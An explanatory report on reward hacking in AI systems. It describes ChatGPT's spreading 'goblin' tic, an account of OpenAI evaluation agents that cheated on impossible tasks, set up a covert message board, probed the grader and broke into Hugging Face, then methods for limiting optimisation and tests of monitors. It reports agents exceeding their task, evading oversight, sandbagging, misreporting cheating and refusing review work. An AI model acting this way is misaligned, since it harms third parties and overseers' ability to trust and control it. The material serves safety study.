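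After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used "goblin" 175 per cent more often and "gremlin" 52 per cent more often. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of all replies but 66.7 per cent of the uses of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per reply as the rest of ChatGPT. ChatGPT also mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons more often than the subject called for, but most of its mentions of frogs were relevant.

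People noticed the problem without any test failing or training statistic jumping. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the word to be included. The increase in its use did not seem alarming at the time. A larger rise with GPT-5.4, which both users and staff noticed, prompted the analysis that pointed to the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training replies that mentioned the creatures with replies to the same tasks that did not, and one reward signal stood out.

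OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI resorted to instructing Codex not to mention goblins and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Outsiders found the instruction before the company had explained it, and PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* describes the guesswork that followed.

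OpenAI has good evidence that the reward favoured the words, because it compared replies to the same problems. Its evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest of ChatGPT is less direct. It consists of two rates that rose together and the many mentions of goblins that OpenAI found in GPT-5.5's training examples. OpenAI also says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and it does not say how large an advantage the reward gave.

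The word "goblin" is harmless and easy to search for. If the support agent had instead picked up a habit of reassuring customers without grounds, the company could not have counted the cases by searching for one word, and customers would have been less likely to find the habit odd.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and they did it during an internal evaluation that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from the internet.

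The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures skill at breaking into software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is told about a weakness in a program and has to use it to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. Most of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

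### Tasks with no honest way to pass

Many of the tasks could not be solved as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that before the incident none of the company's models had correctly answered 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of all tasks but 93 per cent of those that agents discussed with each other during the incident. A task that no model had solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

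The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30 to 40 per cent cannot be solved using the named weakness. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its grader accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

An agent got credit only for a correct answer, and none for reporting that a task was broken. Suppose a pass scores 1 and everything else scores 0. On an impossible task, stopping scores 0, while a cheat with a 2 per cent chance of working scores 0.02 on average, so an agent that maximises its expected score would try the cheat. If a correct report of a broken task scored 0.3, the same agent would cheat only when it put the chance of success above 30 per cent.

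OpenAI traces the models' tendency to cheat to earlier reinforcement learning. The evaluation's scores could not have taught them to cheat, because the evaluation was not used to train them. OpenAI reviewed the records and found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to the experimental model. Some of these attempts had earned rewards. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a high score.

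Training also contained tasks that were impossible by accident. OpenAI describes a case from May in which an agent needed a file it could not reach. The agent left a note in a shared software service asking any other agent that had the file to upload it. Agents working on separate tasks had no permission to communicate. Even so, others found such notes and added their own, using the service as an improvised message board.

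OpenAI cleared the board in early July when it rebuilt the service after an outage. It then restarted its security evaluations with tens of thousands of agents, some of which could work for days. Agents soon set up a new message board, and an agent was more likely to find it the more reasoning OpenAI allowed it. Zhong and colleagues had found that allowing several attempts at an impossible coding task raised cheating only modestly, but the ExploitGym agents had far more time and could build on one another's discoveries.

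### A check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended weakness, and they concluded that OpenAI's grader would read the records of their work and fail them. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so submitting the flags would have been enough to pass.

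The agents' mistake was reasonable, since their instructions also told them that any other approach would fail. They already had the answers, so the mistake led many of them to investigate how the grader worked and how to make it accept answers obtained by cheating. Some hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would help. By OpenAI's account, none of this improved their scores.

This makes the incident an unusual example of optimisation pressure, because the actual score gave the agents no reason to attack anyone. Their behaviour depended on the score they expected. Højmark and colleagues had found the same dependence in late snapshots of o3.

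### Twelve hundred agents

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board by 13 July, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, gaining extensive access to its systems and obtaining some private data.

Wijk and colleagues used AI tools to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. According to these classifications, 97 agents wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 were interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. Learning about the grader seemed to be the main motive in about 60 per cent of cases. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, instead described models going to extreme lengths to obtain test solutions (OpenAI, 2026). The two motives are hard to separate, and Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check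 the classifications in detail.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this in its reasoning, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none tried to.

Some agents also became willing to take risks because they believed there was a second check. An agent that had already seen its flag by cheating assumed that the grader would fail it whatever it did next. Other agents on the board asked such agents to run experiments that would probably end their own chances but might help the rest. One agreed and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

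### Warnings and response

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run using the board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. When the shared service failed a week later, the people leading the response did not know about the board or understand its importance. They fixed the security flaws they had found, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

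Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and shut the agents out on 13 July. By then, most of the agents coordinating the attack had stopped running, and Wijk and colleagues could not establish why. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Meanwhile, agents had turned to OpenAI's own research systems. An alert there on 19 July started the investigation that connected the company's models to the attack on 20 July.

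OpenAI shut down the experimental model, locked away its weights and strengthened the isolation of its test environments. It also extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations that had lacked it. To address the incentives most directly, OpenAI is adapting its graders to reward agents for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This should help, since some models cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues gave them an acceptable way out. But if the graders cannot tell an impossible task from a difficult one, agents will learn to give up on difficult tasks.

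### Was it reward hacking?

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that reward hacking does not fully explain what happened, because a collective of agents shared its discoveries. Some agents gave up their own chances in order to help, which supports this view. Having nothing to lose gave them less reason not to help, but it does not explain why they helped.

OpenAI says that it trains models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and that this habit carried over to settings where the tool was switched off. If so, the helpfulness also came from a reward, though for a different task. The explanation fits OpenAI's finding that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during training. But Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so no outsider has checked this part.

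There is better evidence that the impossible tasks contributed, because agents discussed them far more than other tasks and often gave impossibility as their reason for cheating. But an agent with a solvable task could also have found the board and joined in. Running the same agents on a version of ExploitGym without the impossible tasks would show how much those tasks contributed.

### What a case report can establish

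One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible. After July 2026, developers can no longer assume that agents in separate sandboxes will not find one another and organise an attack. Case reports can also show a mechanism in more detail than a survey of sessions, because investigators can trace a behaviour through the logs to the reward that favoured it.

These three incidents are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. All three were easy to notice, because users complained about one, the word in another was absurd, and the victim in the third had its own security team. Quieter failures of the same kind may be common or rare. All three incidents also come from one company, which, as with METR's list of incidents, probably reflects how much that company discloses.

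Even the detailed figures for the Hugging Face attack do not give a useful rate. The 1,200 agents on the message board were 6 per cent of the total if OpenAI launched 20,000, or 2 per cent if it launched 60,000. Either figure would apply only to persistent models working on often impossible tasks with safeguards off. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in its products. That is encouraging for ordinary users, but OpenAI ran the experiments itself, after the incident, on one kind of task.

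The three accounts also differ in how much they depend on the company's own statements. Anyone could see ChatGPT's flattery or count its mentions of goblins, but only OpenAI could examine the reward signals, so the explanations for both rest almost entirely on its analysis. In the flattery case, journalists' reporting supports OpenAI's statement that staff had doubts before the launch, but describes a more explicit warning than the company acknowledged. OpenAI's admission that it overruled its testers is more credible because it is embarrassing, but this does not make its technical diagnosis correct.

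The Hugging Face incident has the strongest independent evidence. Hugging Face saw the attack from the victim's side and, according to Fortune (2026), published a 23-page account to which OpenAI contributed. Wijk and colleagues studied about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' unedited reasoning, although OpenAI supplied the data and chose the dates it covered. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. They warn that the model made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and could have misled them because it had also taken part in the attack.

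OpenAI has not reported a second training run that leaves out only the suspected reward for any of the three incidents. This is the most informative missing evidence, because without it the company can show that a reward favoured a behaviour, but not how much of the behaviour would have appeared anyway.

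## Methods that limit how hard a system optimises

OpenAI traced its three incidents to particular rewards only after the behaviour had appeared. A developer can instead assume from the start that a proxy has undiscovered faults, and limit how hard the system optimises it. Unlike environment hardening, which closes particular loopholes, such a limit leaves the proxy unchanged. How well the limit works depends largely on what the developer has to know to set it.

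### KL penalties

The most common limit charges a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the training objective as

average proxy score − β × KL( new model ‖ reference model ).

The reference is often the model as it was before RL, and β is the penalty for each nat of divergence from it. With β at 0.5 stars per nat, a change that adds 2 nats of divergence improves the training objective only if it raises the average predicted rating by more than one star. A higher β keeps the support agent closer to its old behaviour, but the agent also learns less from the proxy.

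The model that maximises this objective multiplies each reply's old probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that when two outputs were equally likely under the reference model, only a difference in their proxy scores can make one more likely than the other. Suppose the old agent was as likely to promise an engineer's visit tomorrow as to admit that no visit was booked, and the promise scores one star higher. With β at 0.5, the new agent makes the promise about 7.4 (e²) times as often as the admission.

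KL is also an average, so a large change in how often something rare happens adds little to it. Suppose the old agent cancelled a customer's whole debt in one chat in a million and the new one does so in one in 100. That adds about 0.08 nats, less than half of what picking the better of two drafts adds. A star rating limits the size of such a change, because with β at 0.5 even a four-star advantage multiplies a reply's relative frequency by only about 3,000. An unbounded score sets no such maximum, so a heavy-tailed score can rise without limit at almost no KL.

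If the broadband company retrains every month and uses last month's agent as the reference, the penalty limits each month's change but not the total change. For example, if a phrase starts in one reply in 1,000 and its odds rise by 50% each month, it adds only about 0.0001 nats of divergence in the first month.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training sooner. Training settled at a lower KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was no better than without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a KL penalty worked fairly well but that gradient regularisation usually worked better, with the largest advantage when the reward model was weak. Gradient regularisation steers training away from solutions where a small change in the model's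 parameters would sharply change the objective.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) says that modern training pipelines use the KL-penalised objective after the initial training on text. But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large-scale RL that succeeded without a KL penalty, including a run that used rule-based rewards to improve reasoning. It calls KL control "a last-resort hedge", because the penalty shrinks the range of possible behaviour without repairing the proxy. Some developers may drop the penalty because they trust automatic checks more than a learned reward model. That trust seems misplaced, because coding agents learned to look up official fixes while training on such checks.

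### Stopping early

Another method is to stop training early. Karwowski and colleagues give a stopping rule that requires an upper bound θ on the angle between the directions in which the proxy and the true reward rise fastest. As training proceeds, each unit of change in behaviour gains less proxy reward. The rule stops training when this gain falls below sin θ times the gain from a unit of change in the direction in which the proxy rises fastest.

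A step at an angle φ to the proxy's direction increases the proxy by cos φ times the maximum possible for a step of that size. The true reward's direction may be up to θ further from the step, so the step is certain to increase the true reward only if φ + θ is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently, if cos φ > sin θ.

The earlier two-feature example shows how the rule can help or hurt. The features x and y could add up to at most 4, the proxy was x and the true reward was x + 3y. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 72 degrees, which has a sine of 0.95. Training starts in the proxy's own direction, with a gain of 1 per unit of change. At (2, 2) it reaches the limit x + y = 4 and the gain drops to 0.71, which is below 0.95, so the rule stops training there, at the highest true reward on the route. If the true reward had been 3x + y, but the designer still knew only that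 the angle was at most 72 degrees, the rule would have stopped training at the same point, with a true reward of 8, although continuing would have raised it to 12.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial worlds such as grids and branching trees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases without the rule, and never fell with it. However, stopping early lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. In about four-fifths of cases there was no decline to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward. They recommend the rule where avoiding a decline is essential, and warn that it may not prevent one if the true angle is larger than the assumed bound.

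The rule also requires an estimate of how often the system takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation for anything as large as a language model. The broadband company would do better to have staff grade a sample of chats after each training round and keep the version with the best grades. This replaces the angle with human judgement, and it works only if the staff grade enough chats to notice a decline and can recognise a false promise.

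### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which limits how a system chooses actions instead of how it is trained. A quantilizer takes a base distribution of actions, such as the replies that human staff would write, ranks the actions by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea.

Let D(a) be the probability that the base takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Discarding everything below the top fraction makes each remaining action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

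Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which can be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top-scoring 1% of the replies staff would write, so its expected harm is at most 100 times theirs. If one staff reply in 100,000 leaks a customer's data, at most one in 1,000 of the quantilizer's replies will. This bound holds even if nobody knows which replies are harmful. A system that always sends the highest-scoring reply has no such bound, because it might send one that staff would write only once in a billion chats.

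A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can move 4.6 nats from its base distribution, far more than the 0.08 nats in the example of the cancelled debts. But it could not make those cancellations 10,000 times as common, because it limits each action to at most 100 times its base probability.

Best-of-n has a similar cap, since choosing among n drafts makes no reply more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same worst-case factor as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The quantilizer's replies score slightly higher on the proxy, averaging the 99.5th percentile against the 99th for best-of-100. Taylor proved that no strategy with the same bound on harm does better on the proxy than a quantilizer. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes this result as the important part of the work. Someone who can specify a safe base but knows nothing about the harms to avoid has good reason to use a quantilizer.

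The guarantee depends on how rare the harmful behaviour is in the base. If staff already give improper refunds in 1 per cent of chats, and the proxy ranks those replies highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 gives an improper refund every time. In general, the bound does not restrict any behaviour whose frequency in the base is at least q.

The protection that quantilisation gives also weakens quickly over repeated steps. An agent that picks from the top 1 per cent separately at each of ten steps can make a particular sequence 100¹⁰ times as likely as it would be if staff were choosing. Even if the agent picks from the top half, the factor is 1,024. Ten ordinary-looking steps can therefore add up to something that no employee would do. Picking once among complete ten-step plans keeps the factor at 100, but the company would then need to know how often staff follow each complete plan. *Quantilal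 control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives an algorithm, assuming that the unknown harm enters as a penalty in the reward.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, adds the condition that the proxy must either overrate actions or underrate them by no more than a fixed amount. If it can underrate actions by any amount, the top fraction may leave out the best ones, and imitating the base or optimising fully can then offer a better guarantee. At the support desk, for example, a predictor might underrate an honest "we can't fix this until Friday" that keeps a customer for years.

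Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using recorded human play as the base. In one, the proxy for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and the system that maximised this proxy made the robot fall over. Quantilizers beat the full optimiser on all three tasks. They did substantially better than plain imitation only on the hopping task with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two, so the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" is too strong. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Its base was 380 recorded games, so the top 1 per cent would be about four games, which is very little to learn from.

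How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a comment on a newsletter post from Forethought, a research organisation. A rough substitute is to have the agent draft 200 replies and have software send one of the top two at random. Any given reply is then at most 100 times as likely to be sent as it would be if the agent wrote a single draft and sent it. The same limit holds relative to human staff only if the agent drafts replies the way they do.

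### Limits based on how good the proxy is

A KL penalty and a quantilizer apply the same limit whether the proxy is good or bad. *Correlated Proxies* makes the limit depend on r, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. It also replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average ratio of new to old probabilities, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so χ² penalises large increases in rare behaviour much more heavily.

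Chi-squared is about 100 for the cancelled debts and about 97 for the agent that stopped ending its replies with the company's slogan. Under KL, the slogan change was about 55 times as large as the cancellations, so chi-squared is a clear improvement, but it still penalises the harmless slogan change heavily.

Suppose a policy raises the proxy by g standard deviations over the base. The theorem guarantees that the true reward, also in standard deviations, changes by at least

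( g − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ) / r.

A new policy is certain to do no worse than the base policy on the true reward if its χ² divergence from the base is below g²/(1 − r²). Here g is the gain in proxy reward, measured in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between the proxy and true rewards under that policy, which must be positive. For a gain of one standard deviation, the limit on χ² is about 5.3 if r is 0.9 but only 1.3 if r is 0.5. The guarantee assumes that the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does.

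*Correlated Proxies* measures how far a policy diverges from a base policy by comparing both the situations each one reaches and the actions it takes there. RL from human feedback usually compares only the actions taken in each situation, so it can miss the effect of small changes that accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy in its actions, but patients' glucose levels drifted far outside the healthy range. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply.

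The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without any limit | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599.0 | 9.2 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 16.4 |
| KL on choices | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 16.8 |
| KL on situations and actions | −1.3 | −11.7 | −48.9 | – |
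| χ² on situations and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | – |
| χ² on choices | −1.3 | −12.3 | −74.8 | 16.9 |

Training without a limit was disastrous in every task. In the traffic simulation, where the proxy was average speed, the controlled cars blocked the motorway's slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. Any of the limits prevented most of the damage. In the glucose task, measuring divergence in situations as well as choices made far more difference than switching from KL to chi-squared divergence. For the chatbot, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs.

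These results are probably better than a developer could achieve, because the researchers chose the strength of each limit by looking at the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection and propose a method that does without that information. They let the true reward be any function with the assumed correlation to the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. The worst case works out as

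r × g − √(1 − r²) × √( χ² − g² ).

This lower bound is tighter than the older one. With r = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 1.5, it guarantees a gain of 0.59 standard deviations, up from 0.52. But both bounds reach zero at the same value of χ², so the new one does not show that any additional policies are safe.

In experiments on the same kinds of task, the new method had better worst-case rewards than the method from *Correlated Proxies* and stayed competitive on the true reward. The new method is trained for worst-case reward, so its advantage there is less impressive. A fairer test used 1,000 possible reward functions drawn at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The new method had higher average rewards and lower variance across a wide range of correlations. Part of the improvement came from more thorough training of the program that estimates divergence, which also helped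 the older method.

Liu and colleagues tried a variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This variant shows which features the policy is most vulnerable on, but it lost its advantage when the real objective included unlisted features. They also acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r, the assumed correlation. The broadband company could estimate r by having experts grade a sample of ordinary chats, but that sample would contain no information about situations that arise only after optimisation. The assumed correlation does not constrain the true reward in those situations, and the researchers excluded runs that reached them when calculating worst-case rewards.

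### Limits while the system is running

A company that can't retrain its model can still limit selection when the model is used, for example by having it draft fewer replies to choose from. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under fairly general conditions, as the number of drafts n grows, average true quality either only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once. This makes the best n easy to search for, and their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it using a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores.

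Getting the sample is harder. To learn whether 1,000 drafts are too many, the company has to know how good the top-scoring draft in 1,000 really is, but a random sample of 500 graded drafts would more likely than not include none from that top thousandth.

Soft best-of-n picks draft i with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). When λ is zero the pick is random, and as λ approaches infinity the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If a false promise scores 4.9 and an honest reply scores 4.7, ordinary best-of-n always picks the promise, while soft best-of-n with λ = 5 picks it 73 per cent of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of answers that look unlike the model's usual output, on the theory that the scorer is least reliable on them.

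*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N selection on simulated robots. The robot's model proposed up to 75 short movements, and a second simulation predicted what each would do and scored it for safety and progress. The researchers added errors to the second simulation, such as noise of about 10 centimetres in objects' positions.

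Over all 60 tasks, increasing the number of proposals from one to 75 still raised the share of runs completed safely, from 43.8 to 47.0 per cent. With an accurate simulation, the share was 49.8 per cent. The clear cases where more proposals reduced safe completions come from groups of tasks that the researchers selected because they show this effect. In one group, going from 30 proposals to 75 cut safe completions from 41 to 35 out of 50, a difference that could partly be chance.

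A further result is stronger because it compares choices from the same saved proposals. It shows that a safety filter that relies on the faulty scorer gets worse as the search widens. The filter rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe, but the number of unsafe movements that still got through rose from 95 with five proposals to 161 with 75.

With 75 proposals, soft selection raised the rate of safe completion from 48.7 to 53.0 per cent for one type of error and from 47.8 to 52.2 per cent for another, but only from 44.5 to 45.8 per cent for noisy positions. No single setting was best in every case, and Khattar and colleagues call the method a modest mitigation.

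The simplest limits cap retries, steps or spending. Suppose an agent's every attempt at a ticket has a 50 per cent chance of solving it honestly and a 1 per cent chance of passing the automatic check with a hack. With three attempts, the agent solves about 86 per cent of such tickets honestly. On a ticket with no honest solution, the chance of a hack is 3 per cent after three attempts and 63 per cent after 100. A cap of three therefore keeps most of the benefit and prevents most of the hacks. In practice, the trade-off depends on how often tickets have no honest solution and whether the agent learns from each failure, as the agents in the Hugging Face attack did over several days.

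A spending cap limits the damage from each chat even if the agent is pursuing the wrong goal. Software outside the agent has to enforce the cap and count every way the agent can give money away. With a £30 limit per chat, an agent could still give a customer £90 across three chats.

### Use in practice and the pressure of competition

KL penalties are widespread in training from human feedback. Marklund and colleagues name KL penalties and early stopping as the usual ways to restrain a model in practice. Any company that uses best-of-n has to choose n, and tools for building agents commonly let users cap steps or spending. Quantilizers, the angle rule, correlation-based limits and tuned soft selection remain proposals, tested mainly on games, simulators and small models. Developers can set all the limits in common use by trial and error, but most of the proposals need a trusted base, an estimate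 of the proxy's quality or a sample of true scores.

Competition also discourages limits, because a rival that does not restrain its agent will have a higher average rating. The usual reply is that optimising past the point where real value peaks lowers that value, so a company that stops at the peak loses no real value. In the earlier example of a rating predictor that stops helping beyond 32 drafts, a company that uses four drafts sends better replies than a rival that uses 4,000.

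That reply works best for severe failures. In the chatbot experiment in *Correlated Proxies*, training without a limit left the model far worse than before training, so a developer would want some restraint for commercial reasons alone. Below the peak, however, limits reduce the benefit. The company with four drafts gives up a quarter of the gain, and Marklund and colleagues, who argue for constraining capabilities, acknowledge that doing so also limits the value a system can produce.

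The reply also depends on buyers noticing real quality. If they see only star ratings, the rival with 4,000 drafts still wins the contract, at least until broken promises lead to cancellations or complaints. When the system harms someone other than the buyer, such as drivers who pay more for petrol, the seller may never have a commercial reason to stop.

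## How well automated monitors detect reward hacking

Limits on optimisation make reward hacking rarer but do not end it, so a company also has to find the cases that remain. The broadband company's staff cannot read a million chats a year, but a monitor, usually another language model, can read them all and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check. Even automated monitoring is expensive when the records are long. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, according to Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026).

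### What a monitor can read

When the support agent promises an engineer's visit that nobody has booked, the closed ticket and five-star rating look like a success. The action log contains the promise but no booking. The agent's written reasoning may say that a promise would calm the customer, or it may not mention the promise at all. If the company asks the agent what it did, the agent may answer that it arranged a visit. The action log is the best evidence here, but it helps only if the monitor checks for a booking.

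A monitor's detection rate is the share of hacks that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean sessions that it flags. Most monitors give each session a suspicion score and flag those above a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more hacks but raises more false alarms. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, which is the probability that a random hack gets a higher score than a random clean session. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect monitor.

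### Tests on agents' logs

To test its own monitors, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. It includes 103 examples of unprompted reward hacking and 1,014 records that people checked and found clean. The best monitor, GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, which METR thought its staff could handle, the best detection rate was 87 per cent. The monitors missed some blatant cases. For example, one agent that was asked to make a program faster tampered with the clock that timed it, and a monitor running on o4-mini gave the record a suspicion score of zero.

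Hall and Thompson repeated the test in October 2026 with GPT-5 and several newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to classify the logs. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the strongest monitors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 per cent of the sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports that GPT-5 detected 98 per cent of reward hacking, and that there were three false alarms for every two real catches. Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

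The 98 per cent figure is uncertain. The collection contains about 100 natural hacks, so the difference between 87 and 98 per cent is about 11 cases. Much of MALT has also been public since October 2025, so the newest models may have been trained on it.

A broader test, *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), gave more mixed results. It ran six inexpensive models on 5,021 examples from six public collections. The false-alarm rate varied greatly by model, from 2.2 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. On the two collections of multi-step agent records, one of them MALT, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate than on the other collections, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. The collections also differ in subject, length and labelling, so the test does not show what caused the drop.

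Quan and colleagues left out records longer than 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words). Real sessions can be longer, which can make detection harder still. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, cites work by Martin and Roger in which monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

### Why most flags can be false

Hacks are far more common in test collections than in ordinary work. About half of the examples in *RH-Detect* are hacks, whereas Zhang found severe overselling in roughly 2 per cent of public coding sessions. If a monitor's error rates stay the same, a much larger share of its flags will be false in ordinary work.

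Suppose 200 of the broadband company's 10,000 monthly agent sessions, or 2 per cent, contain a hack. A monitor with a 98 per cent detection rate flags 196 of these. If it also flags 10 per cent of the 9,800 clean sessions, that adds 980 false alarms. The company then has 1,176 flags, of which 196, exactly one in six, are real. In general, with prevalence p, detection rate d and false-alarm rate f,

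share of flags that are real = p × d / ( p × d + (1 − p) × f ).

The table gives this share for a monitor that detects 98 per cent of hacks.

| Sessions containing a hack | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 83% | 96% |
| 2% | 17% | 29% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |

When hacks are rare, a lower false-alarm rate helps much more than a higher detection rate. Raising detection from 98 to 100 per cent would find four more hacks a month, whereas cutting false alarms from 10 to 1 per cent would spare staff 882 unnecessary checks. Checking all 1,176 flags at ten minutes each takes 196 hours a month, or an hour for each real hack found. That time may be worth spending on code that handles customers' payments, but it is hardly worth spending to catch a wrongly issued £5 voucher.

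The harm done by a false alarm also depends on how the result is used. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis began giving a score of zero to coding attempts it judges to be reward hacking, so a false alarm there takes points from an honest model. The developers of *Occamy-1.0* (2026), an open AI agent, use a stricter standard of proof in their audits. They look for signals such as an unusually high reward for little work, then check serious cases against the raw record of tool use. They confirm a hack only if they can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation, and they leave cases with missing evidence for people to review.

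Hall and Thompson recommend using monitors to estimate how common hacking is, which avoids the need to check every flag but still requires care. In the example above, the monitor flags 11.8 per cent of sessions, and a company that knows both error rates can calculate the true rate of 2 per cent. But if the false-alarm rate is really 9 per cent and the company believes it is 10, the same calculation gives 0.9 per cent instead of 2. A safer method is to check a random sample of the flags by hand and use the share that are real.

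### The agent's own account and its reasoning

Asking the agent would be the easiest check. After its cybersecurity exercises, AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even those that acknowledged what they had done often said that the rules allowed it, which may have been a misunderstanding. The broadband company would do better to ask the agent whether it booked an engineer than whether it behaved properly, because the company can check the first answer against the booking system.

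The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal cheating. Models often wrote nothing about it. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts how much it writes at each step, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step where it cheated. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning. It concludes that neither self-reports nor written reasoning is a robust way to identify cheating, and its own monitor also checks actions.

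Reasoning can still help a monitor that also sees the actions, but test results differ on how much. METR found that hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, though it had few suitable records to compare. Hiding it did make sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) harder to detect. METR attributes the difference to reward hacks usually leaving traces in the agent's code, while sandbagging can look like genuine difficulty with the task.

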